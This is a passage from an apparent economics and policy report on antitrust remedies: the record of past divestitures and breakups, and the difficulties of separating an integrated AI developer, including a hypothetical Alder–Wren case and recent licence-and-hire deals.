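These well-known cases aren't a fair sample, but integration alone doesn't explain their outcomes. Giphy and Grail lost most of their market value although their owners had kept them separate, and St. Luke's closed although it had been protected even before the deal took effect. Jeld-Wen had owned the Towanda factory for more than twelve years, but it was still a working factory with its own site and machines and a product that other door makers wanted. The kind of asset may matter more than the time since the merger.

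### How much of the failure comes from integration?

To measure the effect of integration, researchers would need to compare similar businesses that authorities had sold to similar new owners, some after their first buyers had absorbed them and others after being kept separate. No study of completed mergers comes close to this. Kwoka and Valletti's finding that early action helps is consistent with harm from integration, but markets can also change and good staff can leave during a delay, which could explain the same finding.

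Authorities also do not choose cases at random. They may avoid challenging a merger that looks impossible to undo, or, as with Highland Park, find it illegal but leave it in place. Some of the most thoroughly integrated businesses therefore never appear among the divestitures, so the survival figures probably make late separation look easier than it is. Agencies also used conduct rules alone more often after a long delay, which is further evidence of this bias.

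Another bias makes separation look worse than it is. Companies often sell themselves because they are in trouble, and a weak business may fail whoever owns it. ProMedica argued that St. Luke's had been a weakened competitor before the merger. The Commission rejected this defence, perhaps rightly, since the hospital lasted another 11 years after the decision. But its closure makes the argument somewhat more plausible in hindsight.

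A control group helps estimate how many businesses would have closed anyway. Dong and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the divested supermarkets closed, but so did 14 per cent of the comparison stores. Without that comparison, they would have attributed all the closures among the divested supermarkets to the remedy and overstated the damage by almost three-quarters. Kwoka and Valletti's summary gives no comparable baseline for its 44 per cent figure. If 14 per cent of all the businesses it covers would have disappeared anyway, which is only a guess, the remedy and the merger together would account for about 30 percentage points.

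A third of the supermarkets closed, but integration can't explain this because the companies generally sold them under settlements reached before any integration. Weak stores and weak buyers explain much of it, and the same weaknesses must account for some of the failures after completed mergers. Subtracting the supermarkets' 33 per cent failure rate from the 44 per cent rate after completed mergers would leave only 11 points for everything that happens after a merger closes. That estimate isn't reliable, because the industries and periods differ. In the FTC's second study, only 9 per cent of the shops, clinics and similar businesses had left the market, and using that rate instead would make the gap 35 points.

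Whether a divestiture succeeds also depends on what it is compared with. An authority that wants to restore the old market should compare the divested business with what it would have become if nobody had bought it. But by the time a court chooses a remedy, that outcome is no longer possible, and the practical alternative is to leave the business with its buyer. Charles River Associates accepts that late divestitures are harder, but adds that one may still be worthwhile if it significantly improves competition without fully restoring it. Even a smaller Wren that kept only half its customers, or one that lasted four years, could pass this second test.

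The case files prove that integration can destroy a remedy. *Country Gentleman*'s subscribers had moved to the other magazine, and Highland Park's heart surgery programme might not have survived alone. Nobody has shown how often this happens, or what share of the 44 per cent it explains. Integration is probably an important cause where a business's value lies in its customers, staff and shared systems, and a smaller one where it lies in buildings and machinery.

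## What happened when dominant firms were broken up?

Neither size nor long integration makes a breakup impossible. On 1 January 1984 AT&T, the largest private company in the United States, gave up the local telephone companies that served most American homes. It had run its telephone system as one company for generations. Its managers had spent two years dividing about a million employees, 24,000 buildings and 70 million customer accounts among eight successors.

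It is harder to say whether breakups have done any good, because there have been few of them, most took place before anyone collected good data, and economists draw opposite conclusions from the same cases.

### The case that it can be done

Kwoka and Valletti (2021) argue in *Unscrambling the eggs* that authorities dismiss breakups too easily. One of their examples is American Tobacco, which sold the vast majority of the country's cigarettes when the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1911. Although the company bought all its tobacco leaf centrally, it split within eight months into roughly the three businesses that had merged to create it. All three lasted in some form for most of the 20th century.

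Regulators have separated companies more often than antitrust courts have. In 1992, American electricity regulators ordered utilities to carry power from independent generators at the same price the utilities charged themselves. The regulators could not tell whether the prices were right. Further rules also failed, and states then began to make utilities sell their power plants. In Britain, the competition authority made the airport company BAA sell three of its seven airports after an investigation in 2009. The authority's later review found more passengers, lower costs and better service.

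The British telephone company BT is a less clear example because it was not fully broken up. Milder rules had failed to help its broadband rivals, and in 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, considered breaking it up. BT instead gave 236 legally binding undertakings and moved its local lines into Openreach, a separately managed division that it still owned. Rivals then invested in their own equipment, and customers benefited. Kwoka and Valletti count this as a success for separation, but it also suggests that a credible threat of a breakup can achieve much of what a breakup would.

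Companies also break themselves up. In the 1990s, 86 of the largest American companies made 2,307 acquisitions and 1,611 divestitures. The consultancy Bain studied about 40 large divestitures and found that a separation typically took 12 to 18 months and cost about 1 per cent of revenue. These figures show that managers know how to separate a business. They are weaker evidence about forced sales, in which the seller may be setting up a competitor, whereas eBay did not create a rival auction site when it spun off the payments company PayPal.

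Kwoka and Valletti argue that merged firms keep "fault lines" along which they can be split, such as a distinct product or an acquired company that still runs its own operations. A former Instagram employee told a congressional inquiry that Facebook could simply give a spun-off Instagram a copy of the code the two apps shared. But fault lines can fade. Google bought the online advertising company DoubleClick in 2008 and mixed it so thoroughly with its own business that, by 2021, the two economists doubted there was still a DoubleClick to sell. They suggested separating the stages of the advertising business instead.

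They also expect the boundary between merged businesses to be less clear when the two were direct competitors, which do the same work and combine it to gain scale, than when they were a supplier and its customer. Alder and Wren were direct competitors, so the argument fits them least well. The economists do not recommend splitting the core of a service such as Facebook into several copies, because users would probably drift back to one of them.

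### The case that it seldom helped

Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. He had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting an order to split it in two. He found that 63 of the 423 monopolisation cases the US government won or settled between 1890 and 1996 ended in a divestiture or the dissolution of an organisation. In 43 of those, the defendants had coordinated prices or markets, so the remedy was often to close a trade association. Another 17 involved mergers. Only three concerned a single firm whose position did not rest mainly on coordination or mergers: IBM, a Kansas City newspaper and AT&T.

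Crandall looked for higher output and lower prices in nine well-known cases out of the 63, and found convincing gains only after the AT&T breakup. Some of the nine were not breakups in the ordinary sense. The aluminium producer Alcoa stayed whole while the government sold its own wartime plants, and the television networks only had to accept limits on owning and producing programmes. The table lists the five clearest breakups.

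| Case | What the firm gave up | What followed, according to Crandall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1911 | Split into 34 companies | No visible effect on oil output or prices |
| American Tobacco, 1911 | Split into three main companies | No measurable effect on prices |
| Paramount and other film studios, after 1948 | Their cinemas | Ticket prices rose 36% in ten years, against 20% for prices in general |
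| United Shoe Machinery, 1969 | About a third of its remaining machinery business | The sale came 22 years after the lawsuit, as American shoemaking declined |
| AT&T, 1984 | Its local telephone companies | Its share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% to 45% by 1997 |

These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, and other things were changing at the same time. Television arrived just as the studios sold their cinemas, and admissions fell by more than two-thirds in a decade. Standard Oil had been losing market share to drillers in Texas and Oklahoma for years before the Supreme Court ruled. The remedies may have had no effect, or larger events may have hidden their effects, and Crandall concedes that the data often cannot show which.

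He argues that even AT&T's breakup was unnecessary. The 1982 settlement also required local telephone companies to connect every long-distance company on equal terms, and he thinks this rule, rather than the breakup, increased competition. Canada imposed equal access in the 1990s without a breakup, and in less than seven years new companies won 35 per cent of long-distance minutes. AT&T's rivals had about 37 per cent of revenue seven years after the American breakup. Britain required neither equal access nor a breakup, and BT still had 73 per cent of its market after 14 years.

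The comparison supports Crandall's point about equal access. But the American regulator had spent a decade failing to impose equal access, and Crandall himself says the regulator should have been on trial alongside AT&T. A breakup can therefore be the only remedy anyone is prepared to carry out, even when it is unnecessary in principle.

### Why the economists disagree

Kwoka and Valletti mainly ask whether a company can be broken up without ruining it, while Crandall asks whether customers benefited. They can both be right about American Tobacco, because its breakup produced three working companies but no measurable fall in cigarette prices.

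The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Kwoka and Valletti know of no obvious case in which a completed breakup harmed competition. Crandall might cite Paramount as a counterexample, though television makes the effect of that breakup hard to isolate. He wants evidence of substantial gains, because lawsuits and reorganisations are expensive. When the data are this poor, Kwoka and Valletti can count a breakup with no clear effect as a success, while Crandall can count it as a failure.

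Kwoka and Valletti judge a breakup against the realistic alternative, which is usually a set of conduct rules. Their best example is Microsoft, which avoided a breakup and settled in 2002. The settlement required it to document, within three years, the protocols that connect Windows computers to servers, so that competitors' servers could work with Windows. Microsoft repeatedly asked for extensions, complaining that it could not find enough qualified staff. The process ended nine and a half years after the original order, with hundreds of technical issues unresolved.

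Crandall (2004), in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, also criticises conduct rules. He examined them in ten prominent cases and found that they had either achieved nothing, at some expense, or probably harmed consumers. He doubts the value of monopolisation cases in general, partly because markets move faster than courts. For example, the government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, by which time IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered at the start. This evidence is consistent with the claim that breakups work better than conduct rules, but it suggests that neither has done very much.

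Both sides, including Crandall, agree that it is much easier to undo a recent merger than to divide a company that has grown as a single unit. In 1953, the judge in the United Shoe case refused to split the company into three because it made everything in one factory.

### Free patents, 1956

A breakup can affect innovation as well as prices. The Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, owned Bell Labs, which invented the transistor and the solar cell and was probably the most productive industrial laboratory in the world. The government sued the Bell System repeatedly, so economists can compare two different remedies applied to the same company.

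The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department lobbied hard against a breakup, and in 1956 the parties settled without one. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, which were 1.3 per cent of all unexpired patents in the country. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how much other companies built on Bell's technology. They compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own, because inventors normally cite the earlier patents they build on. In the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 in total. Start-ups and individual inventors increased theirs by 32 per cent, and large, older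 companies by only about 6 per cent. Bell itself built less on its old patents, but this loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere.

None of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Manufacturers could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In the final 2020 article, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting gain only in other industries. Compulsory licensing gave competitors the technology but no customers. A licence to use Wren's model weights could have the same weakness if Alder controlled the main ways of reaching users.

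### The breakup of 1984

The second remedy did free the local companies to buy equipment from any supplier, because it made them independent. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates how the breakup affected patenting by American inventors. The patent office sorts patents into thousands of narrow technology groups, and the paper counts a group as related to telecommunications if Bell received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. It takes the change in patenting in these groups after 1981 and subtracts the change in neighbouring groups where Bell had received fewer patents. Patenting in the two sets had moved together throughout the 1970s, which makes the comparison more believable.

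Between 1982 and 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 per cent higher than the comparison predicts (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent). This amounts to 14.2 extra patents a year in each of 75 areas of technology, or 1,065 a year across all of them. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and nearly two-thirds of it came from those that already held patents. Inventors also spread their work over more kinds of technology. Other telecommunications companies increased their research spending too, so they were not just filing more patents on the same ideas.

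The settlement combined the breakup with an equal-access rule, and the study cannot separate their effects. It therefore does not refute Crandall's argument that the access rule alone would have been enough. The comparison also overstates the total gain if inventors moved into telecommunications from the neighbouring fields.

Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the analysis for Standard Oil and found about 15 per cent more patents in oil-related fields after 1911. This evidence is weaker because they lacked earlier records and had to identify those fields from patents granted in the 1930s with the word "oil" in the title or the owner's name. A field that had grown since 1911 was more likely to contain such a patent, so the method may have selected the fields that did well.

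### What became of Bell Labs

An industry can invent more even as its best laboratory declines. Before AT&T was broken up in 1984, Bell Labs had unusually secure funding because local telephone companies helped pay for its research and passed the cost on to their customers. Critics of the breakup expected AT&T to cut long-term research once it faced competition.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated that in the first few years after AT&T's breakup, Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have filed without it, a drop of 24 per cent. But they filed about 16 more patents that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, an increase of 37 per cent. The estimates compare Bell with a weighted mix of companies whose patenting had followed a similar path, made up of IBM (49 per cent), Kodak (40 per cent) and General Electric (11 per cent). The government dropped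 its case against IBM on the day it announced the breakup, so IBM may have had its own reasons to patent more after 1982, which would exaggerate Bell's decline.

Monopolists do not always share what their laboratories discover. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded.

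AT&T kept most of Bell Labs in the 1984 breakup, while part of it became Bellcore, owned jointly by the seven regional companies. According to a 1989 *Fortune* article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote, AT&T raised its research budget from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion by 1988 and still gave a tenth of the laboratory's money to basic science. Four Nobel Prizes later went to work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. But that period begins two years before the breakup, and a discovery made in 1985 may owe a lot to people and equipment the monopoly paid for.

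Bell Labs declined later, after AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996 and most of the laboratory went with it. Lucent shrank drastically when the telecommunications boom ended, and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The merged company largely withdrew from basic physics research in 2008. Nokia has owned the laboratory since 2016.

Nobody knows how much of this the breakup caused. No court ordered AT&T to spin off Lucent, which Crandall says AT&T expected to be worth more on its own, and the crash hurt telecommunications companies everywhere. Still, competition had removed the guaranteed income, and research with no product in sight needs steady funding. Much safety testing has the same need. A breakup of Alder could increase total AI research while the best team of testers lost its funding, and a count of patents would not show that loss.

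The breakup also hurt workers. Hafiz (2022) reports in *Rethinking Breakups* that the unionised share of telecommunications workers fell from 56 per cent before the breakup to 24 per cent by 2001. The decline of unions across American industry in those years must explain some of the fall, but workers who had once bargained with a single employer now had to bargain with several.

### The Google rulings

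In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to separate Windows from its other software. An appeals court cancelled the order a year later, partly because the judge had held no proper hearing on the remedy. It also wanted clearer proof that Microsoft's illegal conduct, and not just its better products, had secured its monopoly. As Rijo notes, no American court has ordered the breakup of a large technology company since, and two judges have recently refused to make Google sell parts of its business.

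In the first case, which concerned search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, chiefly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025. He reasoned that Google had broken the law through its contracts and had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose them. Following the Microsoft decision, he also wanted stronger evidence that the illegal contracts had created Google's dominance. Chrome depends on Google's staff and computer systems, and he doubted that it could be separated from Google without becoming a worse product. AI chatbots had also begun to compete with search engines, which made him reluctant to redesign the market himself.

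He instead ordered Google to share parts of its search index, and some data about what users search for and click on, with qualified competitors. Google may not sign exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI assistant, Gemini, but it can keep paying for default placement. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government appealed in February, so an appeals court could still weaken the remedy or reopen the question of a tougher one.

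The data-sharing order resembles the one Microsoft spent years failing to fulfil. Both require a company to help its competitors by handing over something complicated that only the company fully understands. Compliance may go better this time because a search index already exists, whereas Microsoft had to write its documentation.

The second case was about the software behind online advertising. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers, which websites use to manage their advertising space, and for the exchanges that auction that space. She also found that Google had tied the two products together. The government asked the court to make Google sell its exchange, AdX, within a year, and perhaps the rest of its ad server later. Google replied that no court had ever ordered a divestiture to remedy tying.

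A sale of AdX would have been a remedy for Google's later conduct, because the judge had found that the government had not proved that the DoubleClick purchase, which brought AdX to Google, was anticompetitive. The sale would therefore not have reversed an illegal merger, even though AdX's origin might suggest a fault line of the kind Kwoka and Valletti describe. At the closing arguments in November 2025, the judge worried that an appeal could delay a sale for years, while conduct rules could start quickly. Rijo reports that she later rejected the sale and changed the rules of Google's auctions instead. Google had already said it would appeal the 2025 finding.

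European law is no more favourable to breakups. For most abuses of dominance, the Commission can order a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more.

### Can it be done, and will a court order it?

A large integrated firm can be divided if it has parts that could run on their own. AT&T's local companies had their own territories, customers and equipment, and American Tobacco had separate brands and factories. United Shoe had only one plant, which left no obvious way to divide the company. Breakups can also require supervision long after the firm is split. The judge who supervised AT&T's breakup received 35 to 40 requests a year to relax its terms, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old.

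Courts are unlikely to order such a division in a monopolisation case. AT&T's breakup was a settlement, which the company may have accepted partly because it could then sell computers. The government won both Google cases but could not get a sale, and the FTC lost the Meta case before the judge had to consider one. Divestiture is more likely in a merger case, where it is the default remedy. An authority that wanted to divide Alder would therefore do better to challenge its purchase of Wren than to accuse it of monopolising AI. If Alder had outgrown its rivals without buying any of them, a court would probably restrict its conduct rather than break it up.

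## What makes an integrated AI developer hard to separate?

If a court orders Alder to sell Wren, it first has to decide what Wren now consists of. Alder has moved Wren's staff into its own teams, and both companies' data and methods have gone into the same models. AT&T's local companies, by contrast, had their own equipment and territories to take with them. Much of what an AI developer owns is files, which Alder could copy for a buyer within days. The ability to train the next model is harder to transfer, because it depends on people who can refuse to move and on computing power that somebody has to pay for.

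### Weights, code and data

Weights are the easiest asset to transfer. They are a file, so Alder could give a buyer a copy at little cost and keep using its own. Nobody would have to work out which part of a jointly trained model is Wren's, because both companies could have all of it.

But the copy immediately starts to become outdated. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (CMA, 2024) concluded that technology in this field can quickly become obsolete. The CMA thought the rights to it were unlikely to stay valuable unless a team with the right expertise kept developing the product. A buyer with the weights can run the model, adjust it and use its answers as training material, but can't use the weights to reconstruct the data, settings and failed attempts that produced the model.

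The buyer would also inherit the model's faults. Two testing teams might find more faults than one, but any that both teams missed would affect both companies' customers until the two models diverged.

Training code is easy to copy too, but Alder's code will rely on the company's internal tools for dividing work among thousands of chips and restarting a run after a fault. A buyer with different machines would have to rewrite part of it. Code probably loses value more slowly than weights, since engineers revise it instead of writing it again from scratch. But a copy that nobody maintains may be out of date within a year or two.

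Data probably keeps its value longest. A good collection of books and software is still useful years later, though records of what customers ask become outdated sooner. Alder can copy most of the data, except where a publisher's licence forbids the transfer or privacy law requires users' consent. The buyer should also ask for records of past experiments, especially failed ones, because they could save it months of repeated work.

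### Chips, contracts and customers

Alder could sell chips as a manufacturer sells machinery, though the chips lose value over several years as faster ones appear. Dividing a training cluster is harder because its chips work as a single machine, with a shared network and power supply. Selling half of it could leave both companies unable to train a large model. The buyer would also need software written for that type of chip. FTC staff warned in January 2025 that switching between AI chips, or between cloud services specialised for AI, can take a long time.

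If Wren still rented its computing power, a buyer could take over the contract only if its terms allowed a transfer or the cloud provider agreed. A contract for cheap capacity gains value during a shortage, but Wren's lapsed in the sixth month and was then worth nothing. Replacing that capacity could be hard. Kwon (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that the coding start-up Poolside lost a large cluster late in 2025 because it could not raise $2 billion within six weeks.

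Inflection, the start-up whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024, had helped to build what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world. The CMA found that Microsoft acquired computing clusters as well as staff. Five months after the deal, the remaining company said it would limit free users' messages to its chatbot, Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips.

Customer contracts can also pass to a buyer, but customers may leave when the contracts expire, possibly within a year. By then many will have built their software around Alder's model, much as *Country Gentleman*'s subscribers had switched to *Farm Journal*. If changing models is easy, the buyer could win some of them back, but would have to keep offering a good model to retain them.

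### Why staff are the hardest part

No court can make Alder's researchers work for the buyer. In some countries their contracts would pass to the buyer automatically, but they could still resign.

Many workers who joined through an acquisition would probably have left before a regulator tried to reverse it. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US census records to study high-tech start-ups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. An earlier draft covered about 4,000 acquisitions and 350,000 workers, according to Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*. Kim compared the acquired workers with regular hires of similar age, pay and gender who joined the same buyer that year. In the first year, 34 per cent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years the acquired workers were about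 15 per cent more likely to leave.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, do not choose their employer. To test this, he looked at where people who left each company before the acquisition went next. He counted a start-up and its buyer as mismatched if the start-up's leavers had joined other young companies more often than the buyer's had. Acquired workers were much more likely to leave when the companies were mismatched, but ordinary hires were not.

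The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year on. Kim suggests they may have been waiting until their shares vested and were theirs to keep. At Wren, these workers could be the researchers a buyer most wants.

The study is only a rough guide to AI. The data end in 2011 and do not include people's occupations or contracts. Kim left out founders and anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters, so he missed the quickest departures. Leading AI researchers also have more job offers than most start-up workers did, so 34 per cent may be too low for Wren.

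A divestiture would move the staff a second time. If Kim's explanation is right, employees who individually accept the buyer's offer should be more likely to stay than those who are transferred with the business. But employees who are given a choice can also decline to move.

The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), found a smaller gap in departures when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the start-up separate. This gives some support to early hold-separate orders, although buyers may choose to leave alone the start-ups that already run well. Kim and Kim's *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* found that staff turnover rises when a founder leaves, especially in older and larger start-ups. The study focused on founders who died young, because a death is unlikely to be a response to trouble at the company.

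Staff take with them their tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that nobody has written down, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) also studied premature deaths, and found that losing an employee who had joined in a start-up's first year reduced its revenue and employment for at least ten years. Losing someone who joined later had only a small, temporary effect. A few of Wren's earliest researchers may therefore matter more to a buyer than a hundred recent recruits. A divestiture also cannot remove knowledge from Alder, whose engineers will still remember Wren's methods.

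Authorities can help a buyer recruit Alder's staff by giving it staff records and time for private interviews, and by making Alder release people from non-compete and confidentiality terms that would stop them working for the buyer. In California, the confidentiality terms matter more because non-compete terms are already mostly unenforceable.

An authority can also make Alder pay bonuses to people who move and stay for a year or two. If 100 researchers would each give up $6 million in unvested shares by moving, bonuses that fully compensated them would cost $600 million. Letting the shares vest after the move would be simpler, but the researchers would then own part of the company they were supposed to compete with.

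Finally, the authority can bar Alder, for a set period, from rehiring former staff. Otherwise Alder could wait until the order was fulfilled and then outbid the new owner. But a ban makes moving riskier, since a researcher who joined a failing company could not return. A milder rule would stop Alder from approaching former staff but let it consider anyone who applied.

People who leave may still compete. In another paper, *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020), Kim found that acquired workers became substantially more likely to found their own companies. Some of Wren's researchers might start a new developer before a court could restore the old one.

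### A break-up after 30 months

Suppose Wren had 400 employees when Alder bought it. Alder combined the two companies' staff and training runs, and released its newest joint model in month 27. In month 30, a court orders the companies to separate. The sale closes in month 36. The buyer, Heron, is a business-software company that has money and customers but has never trained a frontier model. The order entitles Heron to copies of everything the two teams built together and lets it make job offers to anyone who came from Wren. These assumptions are fairly generous to Heron, since Alder has reasons to prefer a weak buyer and to hand over as little as possible.

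| Asset | What Heron receives | What it still lacks | Why it still depends on Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the newest joint model | A successor | It may need fixes and updates |
| Training code | A full copy | Engineers who know the code well | It needs technical help, perhaps for a year |
| Data | Most of the training data and experiment records | Material whose owners refuse a transfer | It may need help to sort and use the files |
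| Chips and computing | Nothing, since Wren's contract lapsed | A cluster large enough for training | It rents from Alder until it finds its own |
| Staff and know-how | The right to make job offers | Most of the original team | It may borrow engineers for a few months |
| Customers | Contracts for Wren's remaining products | Customers who moved to Alder's products | Alder runs the service during the transfer |

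If 34 per cent of Wren's 400 people left in the first year, as in Kim's study, and 15 per cent of the remainder left in each of the next two, 191 would still be at Alder by the closing date. If half of those accepted Heron's offer, Heron would get about 95 people, less than a quarter of the original team. It would get about 153 if 80 per cent accepted, and 48 if a quarter did. The 15 per cent and the acceptance rates are guesses.

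Heron would also need money to survive until it had its own model. Suppose that takes 18 months, and that Heron spends the $5 billion a year assumed earlier as the cost of staying at the frontier, or $7.5 billion in total. Suppose also that the copied model brings in $2 billion a year at first, after other costs, and that this income halves every nine months as better models appear. Heron would then earn about $1.6 billion over the 18 months, leaving a gap of $5.9 billion. If the income halved every 18 months instead, Heron would still earn only about $2.2 billion.

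Heron would account for this gap in its bid. Unless it expected large profits later, it might offer nothing, or ask Alder to pay it to take the business. Illumina had to give Grail nearly $1 billion when it spun the company off, and a frontier developer would probably need several times as much.

The court could narrow the gap by ordering Alder to hand over a copy of its next model as well. Heron would then have a competitive model to sell while it built its own. But Heron would depend on Alder for longer, and might decide that receiving models was easier than learning to train them.

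### How Google absorbed DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and took nine years to merge it fully into its own AI research. The European Commission never reviewed the purchase. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) point out in *Google's hidden empire* that the Commission has reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of Google's more than 250 acquisitions.

For years DeepMind kept its own leaders, offices and research programme, but it relied on Google for computing power and lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An authority could have separated it from Google fairly easily then, if a new owner had been willing to cover the losses.

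The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google through a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. Although the founders had run the laboratory from the start, they had no power to take it out of Google.

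In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined group, Google DeepMind, built the Gemini models, and in 2024 Google added the Gemini app team to it. Google said the merger would speed up its work on AI. That goal is enough to explain the merger without supposing that Google wanted to prevent a breakup.

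An order to sell DeepMind would now be hard even to write, because it would have to define what counts as DeepMind. Staff from DeepMind and Google Brain, which merged in 2023, build Gemini together, and Gemini runs on Google's own chips and supports its search engine and office software. The order could cover the staff in London, everyone who worked for DeepMind before the merger, or the whole combined group. The first two options would split teams that work on the same model, and the third would take away much more than Google bought. The judge in Google's search case had doubts about separating even Chrome.

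### When nobody buys the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, there may be no company purchase for a court to reverse. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its three founders, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. According to the CMA, Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Some of those who had moved then helped Inflection's new staff with engineering and technical problems.

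Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business, since each employee had accepted an individual offer, some had gone elsewhere, and Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained the team and the technology together, so the team could continue its plans for consumer AI there.

The European Commission reasoned similarly that the deal included everything necessary to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft, according to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024). Germany's Bundeskartellamt also considered the deal a merger but could not review it because Pi had too few users there, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). None of the three authorities challenged the deal, so none had to work out how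 to reverse it.

In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a larger deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, though Kwon writes that it took most of Groq's workforce. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026) gives $20 billion. Groq still runs a cloud service, and in August 2026 investors, including Nvidia, valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion, about half its value before the deal.

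In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust review. According to Reuters' account of the story, the investigation began soon after the deal was announced, and the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to seek to unwind the deal. Xu (2026), in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, adds that the investigation had reached no conclusion and might find no wrongdoing.

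An antitrust case against Nvidia's deal with Groq would be hard because antitrust law mostly concerns changes in who controls a company, and Nvidia's licence left Groq in charge of itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The department would have to show that the deal had the effect of a merger even though it was structured as a licence.

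A fine alone might not discourage similar deals. If Nvidia's offence were failing to report a merger, the maximum penalty would be a little over $50,000 a day. Over a year, that would be roughly $19 million, or about 0.1% of the deal's price.

Nvidia made a similar deal in August with Poolside, which builds AI models for programming. According to Dina, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside uses to build models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion in the remaining company, which the deal valued at $12 billion before the investment. Poolside's three founders are staying. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal "is not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

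In each of these deals the start-up kept its technology, so an authority would not have to design a package of assets. It could cancel the licence and order the larger company to sell any shares it held. But Nvidia's engineers would still know what they had learned, and a ban on using that knowledge would be very hard to enforce. The authority could free the employees from their new contracts, but most would probably stay.

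The start-up would also need money to hire its former staff back. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. An authority that acted before then could try to keep some of that money in the company, but afterwards Poolside would have to raise new money to compete with Nvidia for them. Still, Poolside has a better chance of recovering than Inflection did, because its founders stayed.

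When a company buys a start-up for its staff, the hiring itself may be part of the harm. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, uses a theoretical model to show that a company might buy a start-up to shut down its strongest competitor for specialised staff, leaving employees with less bargaining power. In AI, they could also lose an employer to turn to if they objected to how a model was being tested. An authority would need to restore a company able to hire them, which cancelling a licence would not do.

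### Dependence on suppliers

An AI developer can depend heavily on a company that has not acquired it. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, in return for shares, some rights to revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers received discounted computing power and agreed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services, so part of the investment flowed back to the investors.

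The investors also received confidential information, which could include models, development methods, and figures on customers and revenue. One cloud company called what it learned a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". All three investors build their own AI models and could use such information to compete with the developers they had invested in. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and the FTC acknowledged that the study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis.

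Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has looked at whether such partnerships count as mergers. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA found Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, largely because their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive. But in the Inflection case, the CMA treated OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's business because it thought Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI.

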